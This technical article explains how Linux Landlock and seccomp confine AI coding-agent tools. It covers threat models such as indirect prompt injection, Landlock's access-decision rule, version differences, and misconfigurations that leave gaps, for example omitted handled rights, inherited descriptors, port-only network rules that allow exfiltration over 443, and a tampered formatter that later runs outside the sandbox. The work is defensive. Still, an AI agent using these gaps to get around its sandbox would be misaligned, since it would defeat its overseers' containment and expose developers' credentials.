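# Landlock sandboxing of AI agent tools: minimal filesystem and system-call profiles, and how misconfigured rules fail

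## What an agent's tools can reach, and what Linux offers to limit them

Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since version 5.13 (2021), lets an ordinary program permanently give up access to files, network ports and some other resources without an administrator's involvement. The restrictions also apply to everything the program starts afterwards. According to the kernel documentation (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*), the purpose is to restrict "ambient rights", such as the access to the whole filesystem or network that a process has merely because of the account it runs under.

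Developers of AI agents use Landlock because agents work largely by starting other programs. An agent is a language model inside a host program that carries out actions for the model, such as running a command or editing a file. Each such action is a tool call. The launcher is the trusted program that applies the restrictions and then starts the tool, and a tool's profile is the full set of permissions the launcher gives it. Most launchers that use Landlock also use seccomp, a kernel filter on the system calls a program may make. Both mechanisms enforce whatever rules they receive, even bad ones, so much of the practical difficulty is in getting the profile right.

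### One tool call

Suppose an agent has edited a Python project and asks for a test run. The host program creates a new process to run `pytest`. By default on Linux, this process inherits the developer's user identity, the environment variables, and any open files that the host program did not mark for closing. The kernel therefore gives it the same permissions as the developer.

The test run needs the source tree, Python's libraries and somewhere to put temporary files. It can also read the private SSH key and cloud credentials in the developer's home directory, and every other repository on the disk. It can overwrite most of these and connect to any internet host the developer can reach. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) describes the same situation for coding agents in general, which can read whatever the person who launched them can read, including a live cloud key in a plaintext configuration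 file.

This matters only if the tests do something they shouldn't. One possible cause is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as though the user had given them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* treats indirect prompt injection as the primary threat to coding agents. In the indirect form, the instructions arrive in material the agent picks up during its work, such as a malicious repository or pull request, a git history, an instruction file for coding agents, or a reply from a tool server. The other possible cause is model error, such as a mistyped command or an invented path. A recursive delete in the wrong directory does the same damage even if no attacker is involved.

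Hostile code can also run without anyone fooling the model. `pytest` imports the project's dependencies, and if an attacker has tampered with one of them, the attacker's code runs with the same permissions as the tests. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for agent tools, therefore counts package scripts and downloaded files among the dangers, along with commands the model writes.

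The usual safeguard is to ask the developer to approve each command. NVIDIA warns that people get used to the prompts and start approving without reading. Even careful reading would not help much, since the command `pytest` looks the same whatever the test files contain. Wang and Zheng note that hostile code can also get around a filter on program names by renaming a forbidden tool or reimplementing it. The kernel is a better place for the check, since a process cannot open a file or a connection without going through it.

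### The kernel's terms

A process reaches the disk or the network by making a system call, a request to the kernel such as `openat` (open a file), `connect` (open a network connection) or `execve` (replace the running program with another). When `openat` succeeds, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. Later reads and writes use this number instead of the path. Brandt, Morris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* that Landlock does not close descriptors that were already open when its rules took effect. If a launcher accidentally leaves one open, the tool has access to a file that isn't in its profile.

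User permissions are the oldest of the kernel's checks. The kernel compares a process's user and group numbers with a file's owner, group and permission bits. The test run passes this check for the SSH key because both belong to the same user. The administrator account, root, skips most such checks. Linux divides root's power into capabilities, so a program can have the capability to configure network interfaces, for example, without the rest of root's power.

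A Linux security module (LSM) is a kernel component that adds a check to the usual user permissions. It can refuse a file access that those permissions would allow, but it cannot allow one that they refuse. Landlock is an LSM, as are the older AppArmor and SELinux. The manual page *landlock(7)* calls Landlock stackable, meaning it works in addition to the access controls already on the system.

Containers use mounts and namespaces, which also matter for Landlock. A mount attaches a filesystem at some point in the directory tree, and a bind mount makes an existing directory appear at a second place. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the whole system otherwise shares, such as the tree of mounts, the network interfaces or the list of processes. If the launcher starts the tests in a mount namespace that leaves out the home directory, no path in that namespace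 leads to the SSH key. If the launcher uses Landlock to block access instead, the key stays at its usual path, but the tests can't open it.

### What the sandbox takes for granted

A threat model states what an attacker may control and what the defender trusts. Wang and Zheng assume that the tool may run code an attacker wrote or influenced. They trust the kernel, the sandbox's supervising process and the agent program around it. They exclude kernel vulnerabilities, side channels, attackers who already have privileges on the machine, and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. The same assumptions and exclusions suit any Landlock profile.

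Landlock is part of the kernel, so a flaw that lets a process corrupt kernel data can bypass Landlock along with the kernel's other checks. Brandt and colleagues cite two such flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, which let a process write to the page cache (the kernel's in-memory copy of file contents) for any file it could read. Landlock cannot prevent this, so the kernel has to be patched. They still see some value in the sandbox because its limits on opening files and sockets should still apply to the process, so an attacker may have to do more work before the exploit is useful.

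Side channels leak information through something other than a permitted read, such as timing or the state of a shared processor cache. No file is opened, so the kernel has no file access to refuse. A more ordinary problem is a tool that exhausts the machine's resources by endlessly creating processes. Brandt and colleagues' sandbox does not prevent this, so they recommend the kernel's separate resource limits (control groups or `ulimit`).

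Developers can do most about the assumption that the launcher can be trusted. The launcher still has all of the user's permissions when it applies the restrictions, and the kernel cannot distinguish an intended rule from a mistaken one.

Even under a correct profile, a tool can misuse the access it legitimately has. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, about the sandbox for the company's coding agent, describes how an agent could alter a code formatter installed inside the project directory. The rules allow that write, but if the developer's editor later runs the formatter when saving a file, the altered code executes outside the sandbox.

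Wang and Zheng, drawing on an analysis by the programmer Simon Willison, warn that it is dangerous to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate outwards. A single sandbox often cannot separate the three because the task needs them all. Wang and Zheng propose splitting the task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never sees that content.

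How much to block is partly a matter of judgement, even when everyone agrees on the threat. NVIDIA lists three controls as mandatory: limits on outgoing connections, no writes outside the workspace, and no writes to configuration files anywhere. It only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. Similarly, OpenAI's default workspace profile for Codex disables the network but allows broad reading, because compilers and build tools depend on files across the machine. OpenAI acknowledges that configuration files containing API keys may stay readable. Under this profile, the test run can still read the key but has no direct way to send it anywhere. That trade-off is reasonable while the network stays off, but much worse once somebody turns it on to install a dependency.

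### Landlock among the other methods

Brandt and colleagues sort the Linux mechanisms by who deploys them, when they take effect and what they confine. The first two criteria account for most of the differences that matter for agents. AppArmor and SELinux can express everything a tool's profile would need, but an administrator has to write and load the policy, and the application cannot switch it on for itself when it chooses. Both are also more mature than Landlock and run on older kernels, which Brandt and colleagues concede may matter more in some places. Any process can apply seccomp or Landlock to itself. However, a seccomp filter cannot safely follow a pointer to a path's text, so it cannot distinguish opening `/etc/passwd` from opening a scratch file, which is the main reason for using it together with Landlock.

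The remaining methods run the tool in a separate environment. Bubblewrap is a small launcher that creates namespaces. A container combines namespaces with a prepared filesystem image and, usually, limits on memory and processor time. gVisor places a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the tool and the host kernel. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng.

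| Method | Who may set it up | What it restricts | Same kernel as the host? | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | Any process, for itself and its children | Files by path, TCP ports; on newer kernels also signals and some sockets between processes | Yes | About 6 ms together with seccomp, in Sandlock |
| seccomp | Any process, for itself and its children | System calls, by number and simple arguments | Yes | Part of the same 6 ms |
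| AppArmor, SELinux | An administrator | Files, network, capabilities | Yes | No figure |
| Bubblewrap | An ordinary user, where the system permits user namespaces | Which files, network interfaces and processes the tool can see | Yes | About 30 ms |
| Container (Docker) | An administrator, or a user after some configuration | As for bubblewrap, plus memory and processor time | Yes | About 300 ms |
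| gVisor | An ordinary user | Direct use of the host's system calls | Yes, behind a second kernel | About 200 ms |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | A user with access to the kernel's virtualisation interface | Everything outside the virtual machine that nobody has shared with it | No | About 100 ms |

These numbers need some care because Wang and Zheng, who made the Sandlock measurements, also wrote Sandlock, and Wang works for the company that publishes it. They timed a trivial command, `/bin/echo`, on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor and took the median of 20 runs. Sandlock added about 5 ms to the bare command, for a total of about 6 ms. Docker took roughly 44 times as long, or about 260 ms. They ran Docker as root, as is usual, while the 300 ms in the table is for Docker without root. They describe no measurements of their own for bubblewrap, gVisor or Firecracker, so those entries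 are rough guides at best. Sandlock would still be faster than Docker even if the measurements were considerably off, because Docker has to prepare an image and namespaces.

How much the startup delay matters depends on how often the agent starts commands. Wang and Zheng consider an agent that starts short commands dozens of times a minute. At thirty commands a minute, a delay of 300 ms per command adds up to nine seconds of waiting, while 6 ms per command adds up to less than a fifth of a second. A developer can avoid most of the nine seconds by keeping one container running for the whole session, but then the test runner and the package installer run under the same restrictions unless something inside the container separates them.

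Every method that uses the host's kernel, including Landlock, depends on that kernel having no exploitable flaw in the parts the tool can reach. Daniel Vaughan (2026) repeats another study's system-call counts of 5 to 25 for microVMs, 33 to 41 for gVisor and 57 to 62 for ordinary containers. That study did not cover Landlock sandboxes, where the count would depend on the seccomp filter. Wang and Zheng say a microVM is still the right choice when hostile customers share a machine. NVIDIA also recommends a separate kernel for coding agents, though not as one of its mandatory controls. However, the security firm Pillar Security lists session limits, boot latency and memory overhead as drawbacks of microVMs.

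OpenAI and Docker have similar complaints about containers but draw opposite conclusions. OpenAI argues that a developer's laptop is a custom environment that takes work to reproduce in a container, so Codex runs commands directly on the laptop and restricts them using the features of each operating system. In TechTarget's *NanoClaw AI agents find a home in Docker Sandboxes*, Docker's president, Mark Cavage, says that containers assume an image nobody changes, while agents start by installing packages and modifying files. He concludes that agents need a larger boundary than a container, so Docker Sandboxes run them in microVMs.

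Kudelski Security's *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, November 2026) compares two products from each side of this divide. Nono uses Landlock on Linux. So does OpenShell, which adds seccomp and a local Docker gateway, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026), a page that recommends NVIDIA's own product. The other two are Docker Sandboxes and Microsandbox. Microsandbox also gives every sandbox its own kernel, according to microsandbox's *open-source microVM sandboxes for AI agents*.

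TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026) reports a test of four sandboxes: nono and the one built into the coding agent Claude Code, plus two that TNG developed, one of them a Docker container. The testers set up a fake application with a file full of API keys and tried six attack vectors. None of the sandboxes blocked every attack, but all did better than no sandbox. TNG had an interest in the outcome, so its admission that its own two sandboxes did not block every attack is more credible than a claim that they had.

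Credentials can be exposed even when an agent runs under a separate kernel. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, which keeps real API keys outside the microVM and uses a proxy on the host to add them to approved requests. The proxy enforced the approved destinations too weakly, so a change to a third-party agent kit could send a key somewhere the developer had never authorised, without a new approval request. Version 0.55.0, released on 30 November 2026, enforces the destinations. The researcher who found the flaw demonstrated it with a test key, and the disclosure does not confirm widespread exploitation.

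Brandt and colleagues observe that many real sandbox failures come from policy mistakes rather than attacks on the kernel. Their examples are a writable directory that programs also search for libraries, a permitted program that is a shell, and a permitted network address from which an attacker can reach others. GitLab, which runs agents in a sandbox on its own platform, similarly says that its network and file rules are simple to state and easy to get wrong.

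## How Landlock decides whether an access is allowed

Before starting a tool, the launcher makes a few system calls that build a ruleset and apply it to a new process. The kernel then checks the tool's requests without involving the launcher. The C sketch below sets this up for a `pytest` run in `/home/dev/project`.

```c
/* In the child process, after fork().
   must() ends the process if a call fails. */
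struct landlock_ruleset_attr attr = { .handled_access_fs = ALL_FS };
int ruleset = must(landlock_create_ruleset(&attr, sizeof(attr), 0));

struct landlock_path_beneath_attr rule = {
    .allowed_access = READ | WRITE,
    .parent_fd = must(open("/home/dev/project", O_PATH | O_CLOEXEC)),
};
must(landlock_add_rule(ruleset, LANDLOCK_RULE_PATH_BENEATH, &rule, 0));
close(rule.parent_fd);
/* ...the same again for every other path the tool needs... */

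must(prctl(PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS, 1, 0, 0, 0));
must(landlock_restrict_self(ruleset, 0));
close(ruleset);

execv("/usr/bin/python3", argv);   /* python3 -m pytest */
_exit(127);                        /* only if execv fails */
```

Names in capitals without a `LANDLOCK` prefix are shorthand for groups of the kernel's access rights. `ALL_FS` means every filesystem right the running kernel supports. `READ` covers reading files and listing directories. `WRITE` covers changing or truncating a file, and creating or deleting files and directories. `EXEC` covers executing a file.

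### What each call does

`landlock_create_ruleset` declares the handled rights, which the kernel denies unless a rule allows them. With one exception, it leaves all other kinds of access alone. Salaün explains that the explicit list is for compatibility. A program written today cannot list kinds of access that only a future kernel can control, so a system update could break the program if the new kernel denied them by default. The drawback is that if a launcher omits a right from the list, that kind of access stays open everywhere.

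`landlock_add_rule` adds an exception for one file or directory. To add one for a directory, the launcher first opens it with `O_PATH`, a flag that gives a reference to the directory without opening its contents. It then passes the resulting descriptor, rather than the text of a path, together with the allowed rights. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2025) states that the kernel ties these rights to an inode, the filesystem's own record of a file or directory, which is separate from its name. The rule therefore stays with the directory if somebody renames it, but doesn't apply to a new directory created under the same name after the original is deleted. A launcher also can't write a rule for a path that doesn't exist yet, so it has to create the directory first or grant the rights on a parent.

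A rule for a single file can grant only rights that apply to the file itself, such as reading or executing it. Deleting a file changes the directory that lists it, so a rule that allows deletion must cover that directory.

The `prctl` call sets no_new_privs. Some programs, such as `sudo`, normally run with the privileges of the file's owner, whoever starts them. Without no_new_privs, an ordinary process could start such a program inside a sandbox the program wasn't designed for, and possibly trick it into misusing its privileges. The kernel therefore rejects `landlock_restrict_self` from an ordinary process that hasn't set no_new_privs. A process with the administrative capability `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` may skip the setting, but Salaün advises against this unless the tool is supposed to gain privileges. Newer kernels can set no_new_privs as part of the `landlock_restrict_self` call.

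`landlock_restrict_self` copies the ruleset into the calling thread's domain as a new layer. By default, it does not affect other threads that are already running. Nothing can remove a layer afterwards, so the launcher calls the function in a child process to keep its own permissions for the next tool call. The restrictions remain in force when `execv` replaces the child's program with the tool. They also apply to the `execv` call itself, so the ruleset has to allow the tool's program file to execute.

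### The decision rule

When the tool makes a request for a path, the kernel starts at the file and walks up through its parent directories to the root, looking for rules on the way. The outcome depends on four things:

- *A* is the set of rights that the request needs.
- *Hᵢ* is the set of rights that layer *i* handles.
- *P(p)* is the file or directory at path *p*, together with every directory above it.
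- *Gᵢ(x)* is the set of rights that layer *i* grants on *x*, which is empty if the layer has no rule there.

Landlock allows the request if the following is true for every layer *i*:

```
A ∩ Hᵢ  ⊆  ⋃ Gᵢ(x)    (union over all x in P(p))
```

Each layer checks only the requested rights that it handles, and its rules along the path must together grant all of them. For example, a request to open a file for reading and writing can pass if one rule grants reading on a parent directory and another grants writing further down. The order in which the launcher added the rules doesn't matter. Their depth in the tree doesn't matter either, although in many other configuration formats the most specific rule takes precedence. Ordinary user permissions and any other security modules must also allow the request.

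The starting point of the walk depends on the operation. The rights in this table all have the prefix `LANDLOCK_ACCESS_FS_` in the kernel's headers.

| Operation | Rights needed | Where the walk starts |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file for reading | `READ_FILE` | The file |
| Open an existing file for writing | `WRITE_FILE`, plus `TRUNCATE` if the call empties the file | The file |
| Execute a program | `EXECUTE` | The program file |
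| List a directory | `READ_DIR` | The directory |
| Create a regular file | `MAKE_REG` | The directory that will contain it |
| Delete a file | `REMOVE_FILE` | The directory that contains it |

Writing and truncating overlap in ways that are easy to get wrong. For example, the system call `creat` needs `TRUNCATE` if a file with that name already exists, and a process can empty a file without `WRITE_FILE`. Salaün strongly recommends granting both rights or neither.

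`REFER`, the right to link or rename a file into a different directory, is the exception among the handled rights. A ruleset that restricts files denies `REFER` by default even if the launcher did not list it as handled, so `REFER` is a member of every *Hᵢ* in the formula. A rule can grant `REFER` only if the launcher listed it, so a ruleset that never mentions it blocks all moves between directories.

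Landlock checks network rules the same way, but without walking up through parent directories, because a port has no parent. It allows an outgoing TCP connection only if every layer that handles such connections has a rule allowing the destination port.

### Two layers and three requests

Suppose the launcher applies a session profile to itself when the agent starts, and each child process then adds a narrower profile for its own tool. Both profiles handle all filesystem rights. For brevity, the example omits several paths that Python needs, such as `/dev/null`.

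| Path | Session profile | Test-runner profile |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/dev/project` | `READ`, `WRITE` | `READ`, `WRITE` |
| `/usr` | `READ`, `EXEC` | `READ` |
| The Python interpreter and the dynamic loader (which loads a program's shared libraries), both in `/usr` | No separate rule | `EXEC` |
| `/tmp` | `READ`, `WRITE` | No rule |
| `/tmp/pytest-run` | No separate rule | `READ`, `WRITE` |

First, the tests overwrite `report.xml`, an existing file in the project directory. This requires `WRITE_FILE`, and also `TRUNCATE` because overwriting empties the old contents. Neither profile has a rule for the file itself, so the kernel checks its parent directory, `project`. Both profiles grant both rights there, so the kernel allows the request.

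Next, a test tries to read the SSH key at `/home/dev/.ssh/id_ed25519`. Neither profile has a rule on any directory above the key (`.ssh`, `dev`, `home` and the root), so each layer would refuse the request on its own. If somebody gave the test runner `READ` on all of `/home/dev`, perhaps because it couldn't find a configuration file, the test-runner layer would allow the request, but the session layer would still refuse it. The main reason to have a session profile is that it limits the damage from a mistake in any one tool's profile.

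Finally, one of the project's dependencies tries to execute the compiler, `/usr/bin/gcc`. The session profile allows this because it grants `EXEC` on `/usr`. The test-runner profile grants only `READ` there, and its `EXEC` rules are on two other files, so the kernel refuses the request. If the launcher had left `EXECUTE` out of the test runner's handled rights, *A ∩ Hᵢ* would be empty for that layer. The empty set is a subset of every set, so the layer would not block the request and the compiler would run.

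### Why a rule cannot take rights away

A developer may want an agent to edit everything in a project except `.git`, the directory where Git keeps its history, configuration and hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically). If the developer grants `READ` and `WRITE` on `project` and only `READ` on `project/.git`, the second rule has no effect, because the kernel combines both rules for any file in `.git` and the combination still includes `WRITE`. Suess (2025), in *[PATCH 0/3] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, a proposed kernel change, describes the same problem with a writable directory `/a` and a supposedly read-only `/a/b`.

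A rule that grants nothing doesn't help either. The walk ignores such rules, according to a comment in the kernel code in Suess (2026), in *[PATCH v9 2/9] landlock*. The kernel returns an error when a launcher tries to add one, unless the rule carries a flag.

Adding layers cannot solve the problem. Let *q* be a path beneath *p*. Every directory above *p* is also above *q*, so *P(q)* contains all of *P(p)*. In each layer, the union for *q* therefore includes every right in the union for *p*, and may include others. If every layer allows a right on `project`, every layer also allows it on `project/.git`.

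Suess's proposed flag would change this by stopping rights from passing down into a marked file or directory. Suess (2026), in *[PATCH v8 00/10] Implement LANDLOCK_ADD_RULE_NO_INHERIT*, gives the example of a home directory that the sandbox may write to, apart from `.bashrc` and `.ssh`. The flag would also prevent the tool from renaming or removing the marked item or any directory above it. Otherwise, a tool could move a protected directory before exiting, and the next sandbox would attach its rule to whatever then had the old name. The restriction is deliberately broad and blocks even a rename that leaves the item in the same directory. The kernel documentation of October 2026 does not list the flag among those that `landlock_add_rule` accepts, so launchers cannot use it.

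### Granting write access around `.git`

One workaround is to grant write access to everything next to `.git`. The launcher grants `READ` on `project`, lists the entries at its top level and adds a write rule for each entry except `.git`. Suppose the other entries are `src`, `tests` and `pyproject.toml`. The first two get `WRITE`, and `pyproject.toml` gets the parts of `WRITE` that can apply to a file. The formula then gives these results:

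| Request | Why | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edit `src/app.py` | The rule on `src` grants `WRITE_FILE` | Allowed |
| Create `src/new.py` | The rule on `src` grants `MAKE_REG` | Allowed |
| Edit `pyproject.toml` in place | The file's own rule grants `WRITE_FILE` | Allowed |
| Edit `.git/config` | Only `READ` reaches it, from `project` | Refused |
| Create `README.md` at the top level | Nothing grants `MAKE_REG` on `project` | Refused |
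| Delete `pyproject.toml` | Nothing grants `REMOVE_FILE` on `project` | Refused |

The workaround protects `.git`, but the tool can no longer create anything at the top level of the project. Many programs save a file by writing a temporary copy next to it and renaming the copy over the original, which requires permission to create and remove files in that directory. Inside the sandbox, these programs can't save `pyproject.toml` even though it has its own write rule. The developer's editor runs outside the sandbox and can still save the file this way, but the new version has a new inode, so the tool loses write access to `pyproject.toml` for the rest of the run.

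Adding only `MAKE_REG` to the rule on `project` wouldn't fix this. The tool still couldn't write content to `README.md`, because no rule would grant `WRITE_FILE` on the new file. `MAKE_REG` would also apply inside `.git`.

The workaround therefore suits a tool that edits existing source directories, such as a formatter, but is a poor fit for a general-purpose shell. For a shell, the launcher needs a mechanism besides Landlock, such as mounting `.git` read-only before it applies the ruleset.

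### What child processes inherit

Every process the tool starts inherits all of the tool's layers. The process may add a layer of its own, which can only reduce its access further.

The kernel allows at most 16 layers, after which `landlock_restrict_self` fails. Salaün therefore recommends building a ruleset carefully and applying it once in the life of a thread, especially in programs that start others that may sandbox themselves. In the example above, each tool has two layers however many tool calls the agent makes, because every child process starts from the launcher's single layer. A launcher that added a layer to itself for each tool call would reach the limit on the seventeenth call and would have lost much of its own access by then.

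The domain also determines which processes a tool can inspect. Debuggers use the system call `ptrace` to read and change the memory of another process. If a tool could do this to the developer's editor, it could make the editor open the SSH key. Landlock prevents this automatically, without a handled right or a rule. A process in a domain can trace only processes in the same domain or in one nested inside it. A test runner can attach a debugger to its own tests but not to the launcher. Two tools that the launcher restricted separately can't trace each other, even if their profiles are identical.

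The same check protects sensitive files in `/proc`, the directory where Linux exposes information about running processes. For example, a tool cannot use `/proc` to reach the host program's open files. This matters for agents because the host program often holds the key for the model provider's service. Signals and connections between processes need separate restrictions, which only newer kernels offer.

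### Files that are already open

Linux normally checks permission to read or write a file when a process opens it, and does not repeat the check for each later read or write. Landlock does the same. When the process opens the file, Landlock also decides whether the process may later truncate it through the file descriptor or, if the file is a device, send it commands with `ioctl`. The kernel stores these decisions with the descriptor.

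Salaün's reason is that a process should get the same result whether it truncates a file by its path or opens the file and truncates it through the descriptor. The stored decisions also stay with a descriptor that one process sends to another, even if the receiving process has no sandbox. Otherwise a tool could open a file that it is not allowed to truncate, pass the descriptor to an unrestricted program and get that program to truncate it.

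Descriptors opened before `landlock_restrict_self` carry no such restrictions, so the launcher has to keep unwanted ones from the tool. Launchers usually open every file with the `O_CLOEXEC` flag, as the sketch does, so that the kernel closes the descriptor when the tool's program starts. A launcher can also close all descriptors it does not mean to pass on. An inherited descriptor for a directory gives the tool less access than one for a file. The tool can list the directory, but opening a file through it counts as a new request, and the kernel checks the file's parent directories as usual.

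Standard input, output and error have to stay open, and they may be connected to the developer's terminal. Terminals accept `ioctl` commands, some of which can control other processes on the same terminal. Landlock's right for device commands does not cover a terminal that was opened before the ruleset took effect. Modern systems normally reserve the dangerous commands for privileged processes. For older systems, Salaün recommends closing the inherited terminal descriptors or reopening them under the ruleset without the device-command right. Connecting the tool to pipes instead also avoids the problem, and most agents would use pipes anyway to capture the output.

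A launcher can also use this behaviour on purpose to let a tool read one particular file. The launcher opens the file read-only and passes the descriptor to the tool, which can then read the file without any rule for the directory that contains it.

### Linking and renaming between directories

A file's access rights depend on the directories above it, so moving the file can change them. A hard link, which gives an existing file a second name, can also change them. If a tool could create a hard link inside `project` that points to the SSH key, it could read the key through that link because `project` is readable.

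`REFER` exists to control this. Salaün lists the conditions under which the kernel allows a link or rename from one directory to another:

- Both directories have `REFER`, from a rule on the directory itself or on one above it.
- The destination has the right to create a file of that type.
- For a rename, the source directory also has the right to remove the file.
- The file gains no rights from the move.

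A rename fails with `EACCES` if the right to create or remove is missing, and with `EXDEV` if the only problem is that the file would gain rights. For example, if a tool has `READ` and `WRITE` on `/tmp/pytest-run`, and `READ`, `WRITE` and `EXEC` on `project/bin`, it cannot move a file from `/tmp/pytest-run` to `project/bin`, because the file would gain `EXEC`. It can move a file from `project/bin` to `/tmp/pytest-run` if the other conditions hold.

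Linux also returns `EXDEV` for a rename between two different filesystems, and programs such as `mv` respond by copying the file and deleting the original. In the example, the copy in `project/bin` would be executable. The rule about gaining rights therefore can't stop a tool from copying data it can already read to anywhere it can write. The rule does protect a file that the tool couldn't otherwise read or change, because the tool would need to read the file to copy it. Programs that don't fall back on copying fail, which can look like a fault in the program. Renaming a file within the same directory doesn't involve `REFER`.

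Salaün also recommends granting rights as far down the tree as possible. For example, read-only access to `~/doc` and read-write access to `~/tmp` is better than read-only access to the whole home directory with extra rights on `~/tmp`. With the narrower rules, each directory gets all its rights from its own rule and keeps the same rights if somebody moves it. These rules also keep the rest of the home directory closed.

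### Bind mounts and OverlayFS

A bind mount makes the same inodes available at a second path, so whether Landlock allows access to a file can depend on the path the tool uses. Suppose an administrator keeps downloaded Python packages in `/srv/cache/pip` and bind-mounts it at `/home/dev/.cache/pip`. A rule on `/srv/cache/pip` works through both paths because the directory has the same inode in both places, but a rule on the parent `/srv/cache` works only through the original path. When the tool goes through the home directory, the kernel walks up from `pip` to `.cache`, `dev` and `home`, and never reaches `/srv/cache`. For the same reason, a rule on `/home/dev` gives access to the packages even though they are stored elsewhere.

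An earlier flaw in Landlock involved directories moved out of the part of the tree that a bind mount covers. Renames and links involving such a directory could give a file more rights than it had before. The fixed kernel checks both the directory's actual location and the place where the bind mount is attached. A program can check whether the kernel has this fix, but Salaün advises nearly all programs not to. A launcher that switched off its sandbox because the fix was missing would leave the tool unrestricted.

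OverlayFS, which container systems commonly use, combines a lower directory and an upper directory into a merged directory, and all changes go to the upper one. Landlock treats the merged directory and the directories behind it as separate sets of files, so a rule on the lower directory has no effect on the merged one, or vice versa. A launcher inside a container should therefore write its rules for the paths the tool will open. If the ruleset handles all filesystem rights, a rule on the wrong directory usually makes the tool fail, which is easy to notice.

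A process under Landlock's filesystem restrictions can't mount anything or use `pivot_root` to switch to a different root filesystem. A launcher must therefore set up any read-only mount over `.git`, or a separate mount namespace for the tool, before it calls `landlock_restrict_self`. A tool that tries to build its own mount namespace inside the sandbox, as bubblewrap does, will fail at the first mount.

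## What each Landlock version can and cannot restrict

A ruleset can handle only the rights that the running kernel supports. The same launcher may therefore block an outgoing connection on a laptop with a new kernel and allow it on a server with an older one. The kernel reports its Landlock features as a single number, the version of its application binary interface (ABI), which is the interface between the kernel and the programs that call it. Each version includes the features of the earlier ones.

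A launcher reads the kernel's Landlock version number by calling `landlock_create_ruleset` with a special flag. It does this before building the ruleset, because an older kernel rejects the whole ruleset if it contains an unknown right. If the kernel doesn't support some of the rights, the launcher has to drop them or refuse to start the tool.

### The twelve versions

Some later versions cover signals, which processes use to interrupt or stop one another, and UNIX sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. A pathname UNIX socket appears as a file in the filesystem, while an abstract one has a name but no file.

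| ABI | Linux release | What it added | What a tool could still do on an older kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.13 | Rights to read, write, execute, create and delete files, and to list directories | Anything the user's own permissions allow |
| 2 | 5.19 | `REFER`, for moves and links between directories | Nothing extra, because ABI 1 blocks all such moves |
| 3 | 6.2 | `TRUNCATE` | Empty any file the user may write to |
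| 4 | 6.7 | TCP connections, by port | Connect to any server over TCP, or accept connections |
| 5 | 6.10 | Device commands (`ioctl`) | Send commands to any device file it can open |
| 6 | 6.12 | Signals and abstract UNIX sockets | Stop the developer's other programs, or connect to their abstract sockets |
| 7 | 6.15 | Audit logging | Nothing extra, but refusals left no record in the audit log |
| 8 | 7.0 | Enforcement on all threads of a process | Run without the new layer in any thread that was already running |
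| 9 | 7.1 | Pathname UNIX sockets | Connect to any local service whose socket file the user may use |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP, by port; quiet logging, which keeps expected refusals out of the log | Send data to any server over UDP |
| 11 | 7.3 | A flag that sets no_new_privs together with the ruleset | Nothing extra, if the launcher made the separate `prctl` call |
| 12 | 7.4 (expected) | Capabilities and namespaces | Create a user namespace and use every capability inside it |

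ABI 3 lets a profile block file truncation. On a kernel with ABI 1 or 2, a test run could empty the developer's SSH key file even though the profile denied read and write access to it.

The gap that ABI 8 closed doesn't affect a tool's own profile if the launcher applies it in a new single-threaded process. It can affect a session profile, because some language runtimes start several threads before the developer's code runs. Without the new flag, a tool started later by one of the other threads would have its own profile but not the session profile. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.0-rc1*, compares the flag to one that seccomp already had. On older kernels, a small single-threaded program can apply the session profile and then start the host program.

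### Which versions people are running

Linux 7.3, released on 18 October 2026 according to TecAdmin's *Linux 7.4 Preview* (2026), supports ABI 11. The kernel documentation of October 2026 already describes ABI 12 because it follows the development version. Salaün (2026), in *[GIT PULL] Landlock update for v7.3-rc1*, lists no capability or namespace changes, so these should arrive with Linux 7.4, which TecAdmin expects around 20 December 2026. Until then, only test versions of the kernel have them.

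Servers often stay on a long-term kernel, which receives fixes for years but normally no new features. Larabel (2026), in *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements, AMD Ryzen Zen 6 Preparations*, thought 7.4 would probably be the next long-term kernel. TecAdmin reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernels, said the following day that he was planning on 7.3. If he keeps to that plan, Landlock on the new long-term kernel will be able to restrict UDP but not capabilities or namespaces.

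Long-term distributions are further behind. Debian 13 uses Linux 6.12 (ABI 6). Ubuntu 24.04 started with 6.8 (ABI 4), and Canonical planned 7.0 (ABI 8) for Ubuntu 26.04. The interim release Ubuntu 26.10 carries a release candidate of 7.3, according to Punto Informatico's *Linux kernel 7.3*. On Debian 13 with its original kernel, even if a launcher handles every available right and grants no network access, the tests can still send UDP data and connect to local services through their socket files.

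The release number is only a rough guide, because distributions offer optional newer kernels and sometimes add features to old ones. Even a recent kernel may lack Landlock if it was built without the feature or if Landlock is missing from the list of security modules to start at boot. Querying the kernel for its Landlock ABI version shows what is available in all of these cases.

### Network rules name ports, not hosts

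Linux 6.7 added TCP rules to Landlock. Each rule contains a port number and grants one or both of two rights. `CONNECT_TCP` allows a program to connect to that port on any machine, including its own, and `BIND_TCP` allows it to use that port as its local port. A rule cannot specify an address or host name.

Suppose a package installer needs to download from `pypi.org`, the main Python package index. The index uses HTTPS, so the launcher allows connections to port 443. The installer can then connect to any other HTTPS server, including an attacker's. If the profile lets the installer read the project, hostile code in a package can upload the source. The rule still blocks connections to other ports, such as port 22 for SSH, but it does little against an attacker who can run their own server on port 443.

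The same problem affects local services. A test suite that uses a database on the developer's machine might need port 5432, but a rule that allows that port also allows connections to it on any other host. To restrict the tool to particular hosts, a developer needs something outside Landlock, such as a proxy that checks each destination or a separate network namespace.

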